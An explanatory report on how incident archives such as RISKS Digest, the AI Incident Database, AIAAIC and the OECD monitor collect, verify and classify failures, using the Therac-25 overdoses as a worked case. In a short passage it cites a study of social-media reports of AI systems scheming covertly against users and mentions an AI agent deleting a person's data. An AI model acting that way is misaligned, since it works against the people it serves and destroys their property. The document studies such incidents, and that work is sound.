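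One possible explanation is that American newspapers had less money. They found that three of the four largest of the 190 main sources, the Associated Press, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, were running fewer stories about software problems, while the fourth, McClatchy, was running more. They took this as a sign that even well-resourced organisations had cut back. But large newspapers were losing money too, so shrinking budgets could still explain the decline.

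Another explanation is that software got better. Testing had improved over the thirty years, and stories were becoming more common mainly in places that were introducing new kinds of software.

Journalists may instead have lost interest. In the 1990s few people had seen much software fail, so even a minor failure was news. Once computers were common, such failures were routine. They could still have been a novelty in Asia, India and Africa after they had become routine in North America.

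Finally, organisations may have become better at hiding failures. Governments and listed companies have to disclose some problems, but private companies can often keep theirs secret.

The data cannot show whether software improved or journalists lost interest in its failures. Either would produce fewer stories where computers are familiar and more where they are new. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need a record of failures that did not come from the news.

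AI databases could have the same problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, describes two opposite effects on the AIID. People report more incidents when AI gets more public attention, but each incident may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that under-reporting heavily outweighs the extra attention, but does not measure either. If so, the number of recorded incidents could level off even as failures become more common, as may have happened with software after 2000.

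### How the AI databases find cases

The three main AI databases still depend mostly on the news, but they search it in different ways.

| Archive | Who looks for cases | Main sources | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISKS | Readers | Press cuttings and readers' own experience | Neumann |
| AIID | Contributors and editors | News articles, with some research papers, legal filings and social media posts | Editors |
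| AIAAIC | Its own contributors, and anyone who submits a case | Public sources, mainly news | Reviewers |
| OECD monitor | Software | International news outlets | Language models |

The AIID resembles RISKS most closely. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 from 123 named contributors and the rest from anonymous ones. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most of the contributors who described their habits sent in articles they came across while reading. Some also used keyword alerts and searches.

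Anyone can contribute to the database, but a few people submit a large share of the incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had submitted almost half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. One of them, Daniel Atherton, had submitted 149. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that the most active contributors are or have been editors of the database.

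A few people's interests and free time heavily influence what the database contains. Richards and colleagues noticed seven incidents involving ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire by sound, and thought the number might reflect the small team of editors who had submitted many of the reports. One prolific contributor told them that he or she stopped looking for more articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out. The number of reports attached to an incident, which ranged from one to 58, is therefore a poor guide to how much attention the incident received.

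AIAAIC also accepts cases from anyone, and people review them before publication. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a newer archive for failures of AI agents, calls AIAAIC manually curated. AIAAIC keeps its contributors' details private, so outsiders cannot check whether a few people dominate it too.

The OECD monitor gets articles, already grouped by event, from Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. When Mengesha and colleagues consulted the monitor, it listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AIID had 1,460 incidents.

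Much of the difference comes from how the software handles long-running stories. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about the same event published more than four days apart can become separate entries. L3Harris, for example, explained the November ground stop 17 days after the first reports. If AI had caused the failure, the two rounds of coverage could easily have become two incidents. The monitor also picks up articles that describe a general pattern rather than a single event, such as a warning that chatbots may encourage self-harm.

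Mengesha and colleagues encountered both problems when they searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged American users' suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The OECD monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. The AIID returned 12 matches, of which six were individual cases. The comparison is rough because the two searches used slightly different filters, but the AIID had more of the individual cases despite having far fewer entries.

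In November 2024, the OECD also changed how it finds incidents. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the earlier method. Anyone who compares the monitor's figures from before and after that date has to allow for the change.

### Which AI incidents the databases favour

Nearly all of the AIID's reports are in English. In Agarwal and Nene's data, the most common sources were the *Guardian*, *The Verge*, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, *Wired*, *Vice*, Reuters and the BBC, all British or American. Richards and colleagues found the same in the copy of the database they downloaded in March 2025, which contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports.

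AIAAIC records countries, which the AIID did not at the time. Of the 905 incidents in AIAAIC in May 2024, the United States accounted for 46.9%, Britain for 6.5%, China for 5.9% and India for 2.3%. Americans use and build a lot of AI, so some of the American lead is real. But Britain is unlikely to have had nearly three times as many incidents as India, which has about twenty times as many people.

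Large companies also appear often. Richards and colleagues found that at least one of 16 prominent technology companies was a developer or deployer in 35% of the AIID's incidents. Tesla, Facebook and Google were the most frequently named deployers in Agarwal and Nene's data. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. It warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies and miss incidents that nobody reported.

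A bias toward large companies is difficult to separate from the facts, unlike a language bias. A company with a billion users will probably have more failures than one with a thousand, and its failures are also more newsworthy. We cannot tell from incident counts alone how much each of these contributes. Because a small firm's failures may go unreported, its absence from the database is not good evidence that its systems are safe.

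Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to favour harm that is sudden, dramatic, new and clearly due to AI, especially if the victims speak English and can make themselves heard. They expect cases that reach court or appear in academic surveys to have a moderate chance of inclusion, and slow, scattered harm to poor or remote people to have a low chance. They based this ranking on judgement and did not test it against a full list of harms, which nobody has.

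Li and colleagues reached similar conclusions about generative AI. They suspected that the public hears too much about sensational and easily understood harms, such as deepfake impersonations, and too little about problems in how companies collect data or build safeguards. They also pointed out that students and employees who use AI against the rules have good reason to hide it. Such use may be very common, but it rarely leads to an incident report unless somebody gets caught.

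News coverage also misses much of what happens after an incident. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used articles from all three databases to study how organisations respond to failures. Lawsuits, regulators' orders and public denials are easy to find in the press, but engineers' repairs, model retraining and changes to monitoring mostly stay inside the company. Because repairs get less coverage, a reader who relied on these databases might wrongly conclude that companies argue more than they repair.

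Coverage also shifts over time. An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the monitor's cases into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage is growing for some, shrinking for others, and rising and falling for the rest. A theme's share can shrink simply because another theme gets more coverage. If coverage of deepfakes doubled, privacy's share would fall even if just as many people had their privacy violated.

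### How far the databases overlap

Using several databases fills fewer gaps if they hold many of the same incidents, and there is little evidence on how much they overlap. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD monitor "likely draw on substantially overlapping" sources, but they do not measure the overlap. Databases also share some incidents directly. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the AIID's 657 incidents.

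Researchers who combine the databases handle the overlap in different ways. Popchanovska and colleagues combined 1,200 entries from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD monitor without removing duplicates between them. Their total of 9,705 entries will therefore be larger than the number of events.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) excluded duplicates when they gathered 1,331 incidents involving children for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. When two databases held the same case, the researchers had to credit it to one of them, and the paper does not say how they chose, so these figures don't measure how many such incidents each database contains. The OECD's software selected 86% of the evidence, so the way it selects incidents will have shaped the findings about which harms children suffer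 most.

Combining databases does add cases, and it can correct for one editor's interests. It does much less about biases that the databases share. If none of the main newspapers covers a failure in rural India, checking three archives that rely on those newspapers is little better than checking one. (Overlap is also useful for estimating how many cases everyone has missed, but only if the databases find cases more or less independently.)

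### Attempts to find more

Some AIID contributors now use language models and Google Translate to follow news in other languages. This is an easy way to find cases that English-speaking reporters ignore, but Mengesha and colleagues do not say how many entries it has added. Translation may not remove the bias completely, either, because a database can include a foreign case and still describe it badly. When Popchanovska and colleagues had a language model extract organisations' responses from news articles, 86.7% of its statements in a test sample were faithful to the source, and the errors were concentrated in articles not in English.

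The main remedy so far has been automation, as in the OECD monitor. *RiskNet* (2026), another large collection gathered from news, tries to reduce the duplicates that automation produces. Its software extracts details such as the place, the people involved and the AI system from each article, finds similar articles, and predicts whether each pair describes the same incident. It then groups articles only when the evidence is good. This should give better counts than a four-day window, but it cannot add incidents that no news outlet covered.

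*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a tool to help the AIID's editors. It compares each new report with the incidents already on file and suggests where the report belongs, but an editor still decides. The tool doesn't find incidents, but it could give editors, who work on the database in their spare time, more time to look for them.

Only one of these remedies doesn't rely on journalists at all. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched social media for signs of scheming, in which an AI system works covertly against its users' wishes, and gathered 895 reports that scored highly enough to examine further. Many posts described the same event, so it merged similar posts made within 60 days of each other and checked 14 viral incidents by hand.

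Like readers' letters to RISKS, social media posts can record events too small for a newspaper, such as an AI agent deleting one person's data. They probably also have a similar bias, since people who use AI agents and post about them tend to know a lot about computers. They do not help to find cases like the credit-scoring model that penalised certain postcodes, because its victims did not know it had penalised them.

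## Checking reports and correcting them

An editor has to decide how far to believe each report. Informal archives have no investigators, so their editors can seldom examine the machine or question the people involved. Editors can wait for better evidence or publish what they have and correct it later. Neumann usually published reports and let his readers correct them.

### Corrections in RISKS

Neumann asked for "sound" contributions, but he sometimes sent them out within a day or two, which left little time for checking. If a reader spotted a mistake, Neumann published the correction in a later issue, often under a heading that gave the number of the issue containing the mistake. He could not change the original, because subscribers already had it. Regular readers saw both, but someone who found the original in a search years later could easily miss the correction.

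Neumann's index listed reports together with their corrections. His entry on the cost of Boston's Big Dig road tunnel cites a report in one issue and a correction in the next. Another entry records that researchers announced the average colour of the universe was turquoise, changed it to beige after finding a software glitch, and then to salmon because of an error in the algorithm. Neumann used his "bogus???" mark for whole stories but also questioned single details, noting that a Dutch royal chat site had reportedly received 3 billion hits, "which seems implausible".

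Neumann's entry on Mariner 1, a Venus probe lost in 1962, shows how well this could work. It gives the explanation he had come to accept, a hardware fault combined with a programmer's failure to copy a bar over a symbol in an equation. It also lists the explanations he had dropped, a mistyped line of FORTRAN and a garbled minus sign or hyphen. *Software Engineering Notes* had been printing accounts of the loss since 1983 and published the better one in July 1989. The next entry explains that the FORTRAN mistake was real but occurred in a different space programme, Project Mercury. Because Neumann kept the old explanations in the index, readers who have heard one of them can see that it is out of date.

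In December 1996 Martin Minow sent the RISKS Digest a summary of an article from the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, under the title "Computer errors cause several plane crashes". Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld who collected reports on such accidents, disagreed with it and discussed it at length with Minow and Danny Kohn, a reader in Sweden. Neumann suggested that Ladkin briefly summarise the discussion, and the summary appeared in the next issue, RISKS Digest's *Volume 18, Issue 66* (1996). Ladkin had counted 11 assertions in Minow's item and found ten misleading or false, including the title.

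The newspaper had relied on four crashes. It claimed that the investigation of a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, had blamed a breakdown of contact between pilot and computer. Ladkin replied that the investigators' report reached no such conclusion, and told readers where to find the report. The newspaper also suggested that a computer error had put one of a Lauda Air plane's engines into reverse over Thailand in 1991. Ladkin answered that a computer error could not have done this alone, because a hydraulic safety device would also have had to fail. The newspaper itself had admitted that it was unclear why a Russian airliner hit a mountain on Svalbard.

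Minow distanced himself from the article and corrected his own translation of its title, which should have read "computer errors *a* cause of several plane crashes". He pointed out that the technical terms had gone from English into Swedish, then into newspaper Swedish, and back into English. Ladkin also reported that Kohn still thought the article was fully correct.

The fourth crash, at Gottröra in Sweden, shows that corrections can also be wrong. According to the newspaper, one of the better theories was that a computer had run an engine at full power and destroyed it. Ladkin understood that nobody had determined a probable cause, but Swedish investigators had published one in 1993. Ice from the wings had damaged the engines, and an automatic system that the pilots did not know about had then increased the thrust. The newspaper had mistaken the increased thrust, a contributory factor,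 for the main cause, and Ladkin's correction did not mention it.

### The first reports of the Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, is known to have given six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Five of the overdoses had already happened when RISKS Digest's *RISKS-3.11* (1986) appeared on 23 June. Karen Sollins had earlier sent in a *Boston Globe* story about the machine, and David Parnas had commented that it should not have accepted an unsafe combination of settings and that fast typing seemed to upset its timing. *RISKS-3.11* opened with a message from Jon Jacky, who worked in a radiation therapy department in Seattle and later wrote the column on medical electronics.

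When Jacky first read about the accidents in the *New York Times*, he thought they were physically impossible. The patients had reportedly received 17,000 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) in a single session. A whole course of treatment was usually 4,000 to 6,000 rads, and the machines delivered about 100 rads a minute.

Jacky then offered a guess, stressing that he did not know this machine and was only speculating. Machines of this kind either aim an electron beam straight at the patient or put a metal target in its path to produce X-rays. Jacky suspected that X-rays needed a much stronger beam, and that the machine had turned up the current before the target was in place. He also supposed that the machine had an interlock, which physically keeps the beam off when the settings are unsafe, and that this interlock might have been broken.

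Jacky was nearly right about the beam, but the Therac-25 lacked the independent interlock he assumed it had, and its absence was a large part of the explanation. The *Globe* story, as Jacky paraphrased it, said the operator had changed from electrons to X-rays, the reverse of what happened. An archive that filed these accounts as fact would have recorded the sequence backwards and listed a safeguard that did not exist. Because Jacky had labelled his guesses, readers could discard them when better evidence came.

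### What the investigation found

That evidence took seven years to become available. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators. They looked for more than one source for the important facts, and they judged that earlier accounts were oversimplified, "with misleading omissions".

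Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of the computer. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. One programmer had written that software over several years, partly by adapting code from older machines. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no reason for the figure.

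The Therac-20 had one of the same software faults. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that the machine's fuses blew and its breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students practised on it. After the accidents, he traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance.

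A timing error in the software of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, killed two patients in Tyler, Texas. Most treatments used X-rays, so the operator typed "x" out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electrons. Two parts of the program used this setting separately. One set the strength of the beam and then spent about eight seconds adjusting magnets, and for most of that time it could not detect a change to the setting. The other moved a turntable that carried the equipment for each kind of treatment, and it did detect the change. If the operator finished editing within eight seconds, the turntable was in position for electrons while the beam was still set for X-rays, which need roughly 100 times the current. The software did not check for this mismatch.

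The first Tyler patient was supposed to receive 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. But the display showed an underdose and the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed.

A different fault caused the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program checked the turntable's position only if a counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on each of the hundreds of passes it made while setting up a treatment, but the counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give the "set" command on one of those passes, while the turntable was still in the position for lining up the patient with a light. The patient should have received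 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

The first explanation was wrong in most of the six cases:

| Overdose | First explanation | Leveson and Turner's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | The patient's disease, or a normal reaction to treatment | An overdose; exact fault unknown |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | A faulty switch on the turntable | Probably software, possibly the counter |
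| Yakima, December 1985 | "Cause unknown", after the staff had ruled out a heating pad | An overdose; exact fault unknown |
| Tyler, March 1986 | An electric shock | The editing fault |
| Tyler, April 1986 | An overdose | The editing fault |
| Yakima, January 1987 | The beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position | The same, because of the counter |

### The maker's replies and the gaps in reporting

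AECL repeatedly told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. After the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers said it could not. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It then announced that its modifications had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude".

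The physicist at the hospital in Yakima later wrote that the staff had not suspected the machine because of the new safety devices and the promised improvement. When they asked AECL in January 1986, it replied that "this damage could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac ..." and that there had apparently been no similar cases. By then the patient in Marietta had sued AECL, and AECL had investigated the injury in Hamilton. The physicist at the Tyler hospital said that AECL staff also told him, after the first overdose there, that they knew of no such accidents.

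The parties disagreed about when AECL learned of the Marietta case. Its quality assurance manager told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the company first heard of the injury from a lawsuit in March 1986. According to Still, AECL had official notice of the suit in November 1985. Leveson and Turner printed both accounts, gave 13 November 1985 as the filing date, and concluded that some AECL administrators must have known about the injury. Their treatment is a good model for an archive because it preserves both accounts without treating them as equally likely when a document supports one.

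The regulators often knew little more than the hospitals. American rules then required manufacturers and importers to report serious injuries, but not hospitals, and the FDA apparently heard about Marietta only after the Tyler accidents. It heard about Tyler first from the Texas health department. Congress's auditors estimated that the FDA knew of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. (Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990.)

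AECL's warnings to users were also poor. After the Hamilton accident, it wrote to four American users and told them to check the position of a part before each treatment, but did not mention that anyone had been hurt. After the Tyler accidents, it wrote to every user and told them to take the cap off the cursor-up key and tape the switch contacts open. The FDA objected that this letter described neither the defect nor the danger. Users had learned most of what they knew about the accidents from one another.

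A public archive could have helped here even if nobody knew what was wrong with the machine. Suppose somebody had added the Marietta lawsuit to it as an alleged overdose in November 1985, when four of the six overdoses were still to come. The staff in Yakima could have found the entry and seen that AECL was wrong to say there were no similar cases. They might still have believed the company, but they would have had a reason to telephone Marietta. This is a strong argument for the AIID's practice of accepting allegations, as long as the entry clearly labels them as allegations.

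### What no press archive could have learned

An archive that relied on the press could not have found the cause. The Tyler hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the first fault by working with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

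Other evidence came out only in lawsuits and official correspondence. The operator testified that she had learned in training that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported that on some days the machine showed about 40 dose-rate malfunctions. AECL did not release the program, so Leveson and Turner had to work from the description of the faulty code that the company gave the FDA. Outsiders could get these papers by 1993, but somebody still had to collect and compare them, which is more than a volunteer editor can do for hundreds of cases.

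Even Leveson and Turner could not establish some facts. They could not find out what training the programmer had, because none of the AECL employees questioned in one lawsuit knew, and the parties settled before the lawyers could question the programmer. They also could not determine the exact doses, because different clinics got very different results when they simulated the faults.

Leveson and Turner considered "software error" a nearly useless label for the six cases, because it suggests that the only remedies are perfect software or no software at all. They also blamed AECL's failure to follow up reports, its decision to do without interlocks, its apparently poor software engineering and its unrealistic risk estimates. Ladkin made the same complaint about the air crash story, that people pick one of many contributing factors and call it the cause.

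### How the AIID's editors handle doubtful cases

The AIID's editors also work mainly from press reports, legal allegations and other public statements. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems the editors had met by the time the database held more than 750 incidents.

Editors first have to decide which reports belong together. They can give a single event its own incident number if there is enough reporting on it, as with a deepfake that targeted the Ukrainian president's wife, Olena Zelenska. If journalists describe only a continuing campaign, such as Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine, the editors file the campaign as one incident. The editors therefore don't fully control the decision, because a journalist may already have merged many events into one story and left out the details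 needed to separate them.

The Therac-25 was not an AI system, but it shows how hard this sorting can be even with good evidence. The AIID requires variants of an incident to share its causes, so the second Tyler overdose is a variant of the first, and the Yakima overdose of 1987 is a separate incident. Nobody knows which fault caused the other three, so the six overdoses could count as two to five incidents. An editor in the summer of 1986 would have known even less about the causes.

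An incident's dates can also be hard to establish. In Incident 101, the Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could not tell when the authorities had introduced the harmful parts of the algorithm. They also could not tell when the harm ended, because many children had gone into foster care and the families had suffered severe financial losses. It is also debatable whether this was one incident or one for each family.

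A single date can mislead even when the event was brief. The first Yakima patient received her overdose in December 1985, tissue death developed six to eight months later, and the hospital recognised the cause only in February 1987. An archive would avoid this problem by recording separate dates for the event, its discovery and its publication.

Paeth and colleagues say little about how to name the people and companies involved, and the titles they cite are inconsistent. The title of incident 585 describes Kremlin-linked entities as "allegedly" using generative AI to spread disinformation in Latin America. The title of incident 602, from the same editor in the same year, presents Russia's use of AI in such campaigns as fact. The evidence may have been stronger in the second case, but readers cannot tell from the titles.

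Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the AIID's main editing method "does not explicitly address" uncertainty. The people who later classify the incidents have to deal with it. One classification scheme, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, marks each technical finding as "known" or "potential". It also records the classifier's reasons and the supporting passage, so that a later editor can upgrade or downgrade the finding. This is more precise than Neumann's question marks, but at the time it covered only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database. For the rest, readers had little more than the word "alleged" in the definition of an incident, which applies equally to strong cases, such as the Dutch scandal that brought down a government, and weak ones, such as an unconfirmed claim about one car.

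Some harms are uncertain because no individual victim can be identified. Incident 348 concerns a finding that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result, but it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. The editors include such cases because the damage to society may be serious, though they find them the hardest to analyse and compare.

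### A disputed crash

Incident 434, "Sudden Braking by Tesla Allegedly on Self-Driving Mode Caused Multi-Car Pileup in Tunnel", tests most of these steps. It looks easy to group and date, since it was one crash in one place. But "allegedly" applies only to the driving mode, and if the driver was in control, the pile-up was not an AI incident. The title states as fact that the braking caused the pile-up.

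The car's records might show who was driving, but newspaper readers do not have them. Paeth and colleagues warn that company logs may be incomplete, corrupted or deliberately destroyed, and that a model may have changed since the event. They expect gaps to remain even where the law requires companies to report.

Grouping also becomes harder when entries may overlap. Incident 711 covers an American regulator's new investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Some of those crashes may already have their own incident numbers, which would mean the database records them twice, while others may appear only under Incident 711. Official reports often group such crashes without giving enough detail to tell them apart.

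If the records eventually showed that the driver of the car in the tunnel had been in control, it would be better for the AIID's editors to keep the page for incident 434, exclude it from counts of AI incidents, and state the rejected explanation next to the new one, as Neumann did with Mariner 1. Deleting the page would make the current database more accurate, but people who had read about the supposed AI crash elsewhere would find no correction. Researchers could compare old and new versions of the AIID's downloadable data, but few ordinary readers would do so.

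## Classifying incidents

After editors have established what facts they can about a case, they label it so that readers can find similar ones. A label can record the harm (a death, a loss of privacy), the cause (a programming error, deliberate misuse) or the setting (a hospital, a police force). Press reports nearly always include the setting and usually the harm, but seldom the cause, which is what an engineer most wants to know.

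### Neumann's headings and symbols

Neumann sorted his index in two ways at once. He put each entry under one of 39 headings and marked most entries with symbols.

The headings follow no single principle. "Ships" is a setting, "Insurance Frauds" is a kind of harm, and "Calendar/Date/Clock Problems including Y2K" is a cause. If a date error had grounded an airline, Neumann could have filed the case under the clock heading or under "Commercial Aviation". He marked items with @ if he had also listed them under another heading.

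The heading "Robots and Artificial Intelligence" names a type of technology, so it overlaps with nearly all the other headings. Pairing the two made sense in the 1980s, when the machines were often industrial robots, like the 2,500-pound one that came up behind an operator in 1984 and killed him. The pairing works less well for AI used in cars, hospitals and police stations, because each of those had its own heading.

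The 22 symbols are more useful. Neumann gave them as a plain list, but they fall into five groups:

| What the symbol records | Symbols |
|---|---|
| Harm | **!** death; **\*** possible danger to life or safety; **$** loss of money or other resources; **P** abuse of privacy or rights |
| Kind of trouble | **S** security, integrity or misuse; **V** failure to keep working through attacks or malfunctions |
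| People | **H** deliberate misuse; **h** accidental misuse; **I** insider; **O** outsider |
| Cause | **r** requirements; **d** development; **f** flaw in design or implementation; **i** confusion between people and the machine; **e** faulty maintenance or upgrade; **A** weak authentication, access control or accountability; **m** hardware malfunction; **M** interference; **a** animals |
| Other | **+** beneficial; **-** a problem that fits nothing above; **@** also listed elsewhere |

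Neumann combined these codes freely. He gave the code *\*hi(f?)* to an incident in which a driver trusted a car navigation system and ended up inside a supermarket. Somebody could have been hurt (\*), the driver made an honest mistake (h) and misunderstood the machine (i), and the software may also have been at fault (f?). He gave the code *$drfh* to a £130 million inventory system that the British Ministry of Defence scrapped, meaning that money was lost through bad development, bad requirements, design flaws and human error.

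These codes take seconds to write and can record several causes, which suits failures like the Therac-25 overdoses. But they don't show which cause mattered most, and the order of the letters seems to mean nothing. Some letters are also very broad, such as "f", which can stand for a flaw in the design, the hardware or the software.

Neumann also assigned all the codes himself, and he was not always consistent. He listed the propane company's botched database conversion twice, coding it *he* in one entry and *e* in the other, although both cite the same issue of RISKS. A researcher's count of human errors would depend on which entry was kept.

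### From Neumann's list of causes to AI failures

In his 1995 book, Neumann listed ten sources of computer problems. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, considered using the list for AI but decided against it because it covered hardware, which did not interest them, and gave less detail about software than they wanted.

They built their own scheme on earlier work by Yampolskiy, and it has four parts:

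- **Consequences:** physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural, for an individual, a corporation or a community.
- **Agency:** accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious.
- **Preventability:** four levels, from trivially preventable to unpreventable.
- **Stage:** concept, design, development, testing, operation or decommissioning.

Much of Neumann's list reappears in this scheme under other names:

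| Neumann's source of problems | Nearest label in Scott and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Concept or design stage |
| System design | Design stage |
| Software implementation | Development stage |
| Mistakes in use | Operation stage, accidental or negligent |
| Wilful misuse | Intentional or malicious |
| Analysis of concepts, design and implementation | Testing stage, roughly |
| Evolution, maintenance and decommissioning | Operation or decommissioning stage |
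| Hardware implementation | None |
| Equipment malfunction | None |
| Environment and natural causes | None |

Scott and Yampolskiy's biggest change is to ask how far people were to blame. Neumann used letter codes to separate deliberate misuse from accidents, but he had no symbol for negligence.

Negligence is hard to judge from outside. Scott and Yampolskiy call a failure negligent if somebody could reasonably have foreseen it, and accidental otherwise. They label face recognition systems that could not see black people as negligent, but they label other biased systems, including Amazon's hiring software and a program that predicted reoffending in Wisconsin, as accidental. It is not obvious why only the face recognition failures were foreseeable. They acknowledge that labels for agency and preventability are unavoidably subjective.

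Their boundaries are also loose. They exclude hardware but classify a design bug in Intel's chips. They define a failure as a system's inability to perform its expected function, yet they include Chinese software that blocks mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre, even though they say the software does exactly what its makers intended. They count it because many Western observers would consider its effects harmful. Recording such harm is reasonable, but it doesn't fit their definition of failure.

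Scott and Yampolskiy classify the Therac-25 case as one of negligence that physically harmed individuals, was preventable with some difficulty, and involved faults in design, development and operation. These labels fit Leveson and Turner's findings, but an engineer who read only the labels would not learn that the manufacturer had dropped the independent interlocks, which is the most useful thing to know about the case.

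### Do the same kinds of failure recur?

Labels can also help show whether people keep making the same mistakes, a question Neumann raised repeatedly. In new material for *Computer-Related Risks*, Neumann (1999) wrote that he had seen many new instances of old problems since the book came out, "but relatively few new types of problems".

Neumann's examples support this. America Online, then a large internet provider, lost service for an hour in June 1996 when a planned software upgrade went wrong. In August, new software installed during maintenance took its systems down for about 19 hours, days after a representative had called them "virtually immune" to such an outage. Another upgrade caused a failure of more than two hours the following February. All three would get an "e" in his symbols.

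In *Classifying Information Systems Risks*, Wiesche, Keskinov and colleagues (2013) looked for recurring risks in the RISKS archive without relying on Neumann's labels. They described the archive as the largest and oldest public collection of its kind, and used text mining to search it for patterns of words. They found that some types of risk tend to recur, and distinguished these from risks that organisations can control. They also concluded that risks had become more interconnected.

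This supports Neumann's impression, and it is useful that a software analysis of the text gave a similar result. But the evidence is not fully independent, because Neumann had chosen the text. If he and his readers found botched upgrades interesting, reports of botched upgrades would keep appearing in the archive.

Whether a failure counts as a recurrence also depends on how broad the categories are. With only 22 symbols, almost any new failure will resemble an old one. Recurrence within a category as narrow as "upgrade that disconnects an internet provider" would be much rarer, and much better evidence that nobody had learned from the earlier case.

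### The AIID's three taxonomies

The AI Incident Database has no official taxonomy. Outside groups contribute their own and, according to the database's *List of taxonomies*, remain responsible for them. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write that having several taxonomies is useful because each helps answer a different question, but that none covers the whole database.

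| Taxonomy | Mainly labels | Who applies it | Incidents labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Harm and setting | Trained people, two per incident | Nearly 300 |
| GMF | Technical cause | Experts in machine learning | 188 by 2024 |
| MIT | Type of risk, and who or what caused it | A language model | 988 |

#### CSET

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed its taxonomy for people who work on public policy. The taxonomy separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. It also records the sector and how much control people had over the system.

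CSET's annotators first decide whether an incident involved AI harm. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* lists four conditions: there is a harm, somebody or something experienced it, an AI system was involved, and the harm can be directly linked to that system's behaviour. The harm may have already happened or still be possible. Many incidents in the database don't meet these conditions, and excluding them changes the comparison between sectors. Education has 15 incidents and law enforcement 16, but only six of the education incidents meet CSET's definition of harm, compared with 14 of the law enforcement incidents.

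Two people classified each incident independently, colleagues reviewed the results, and CSET spot-checked a random selection before publication. This is the most careful of the three procedures, and it was slow. CSET labelled nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. At that pace, labelling the 1,460 incidents in the database in spring 2026 would take almost ten years, though CSET was also developing its taxonomy during those two years of labelling.

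#### GMF

Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) is the taxonomy whose labels editors mark as "known" or "potential". Its designers wanted to classify technical causes even when the press had not reported any. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, describe how an annotator does this:

1. Read the reports and label the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition.
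2. Look up earlier incidents in which a system had the same goal.
3. Use those incidents and expert knowledge to infer which methods the system probably used.
4. Look up incidents with similar methods, and infer which technical failures probably caused the harm.

The annotators labeled the first 41 incidents with an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 failures each. They marked 51% of their labels as "potential".

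Each step involves more guesswork. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common goal, autonomous driving, is "known" in 37 incidents, while the most common "potential" goals have one incident each. Convolutional neural networks, a standard method of analysing images, are "known" in 47 incidents and "potential" in 39. News reports include a system's goals but often omit its methods.

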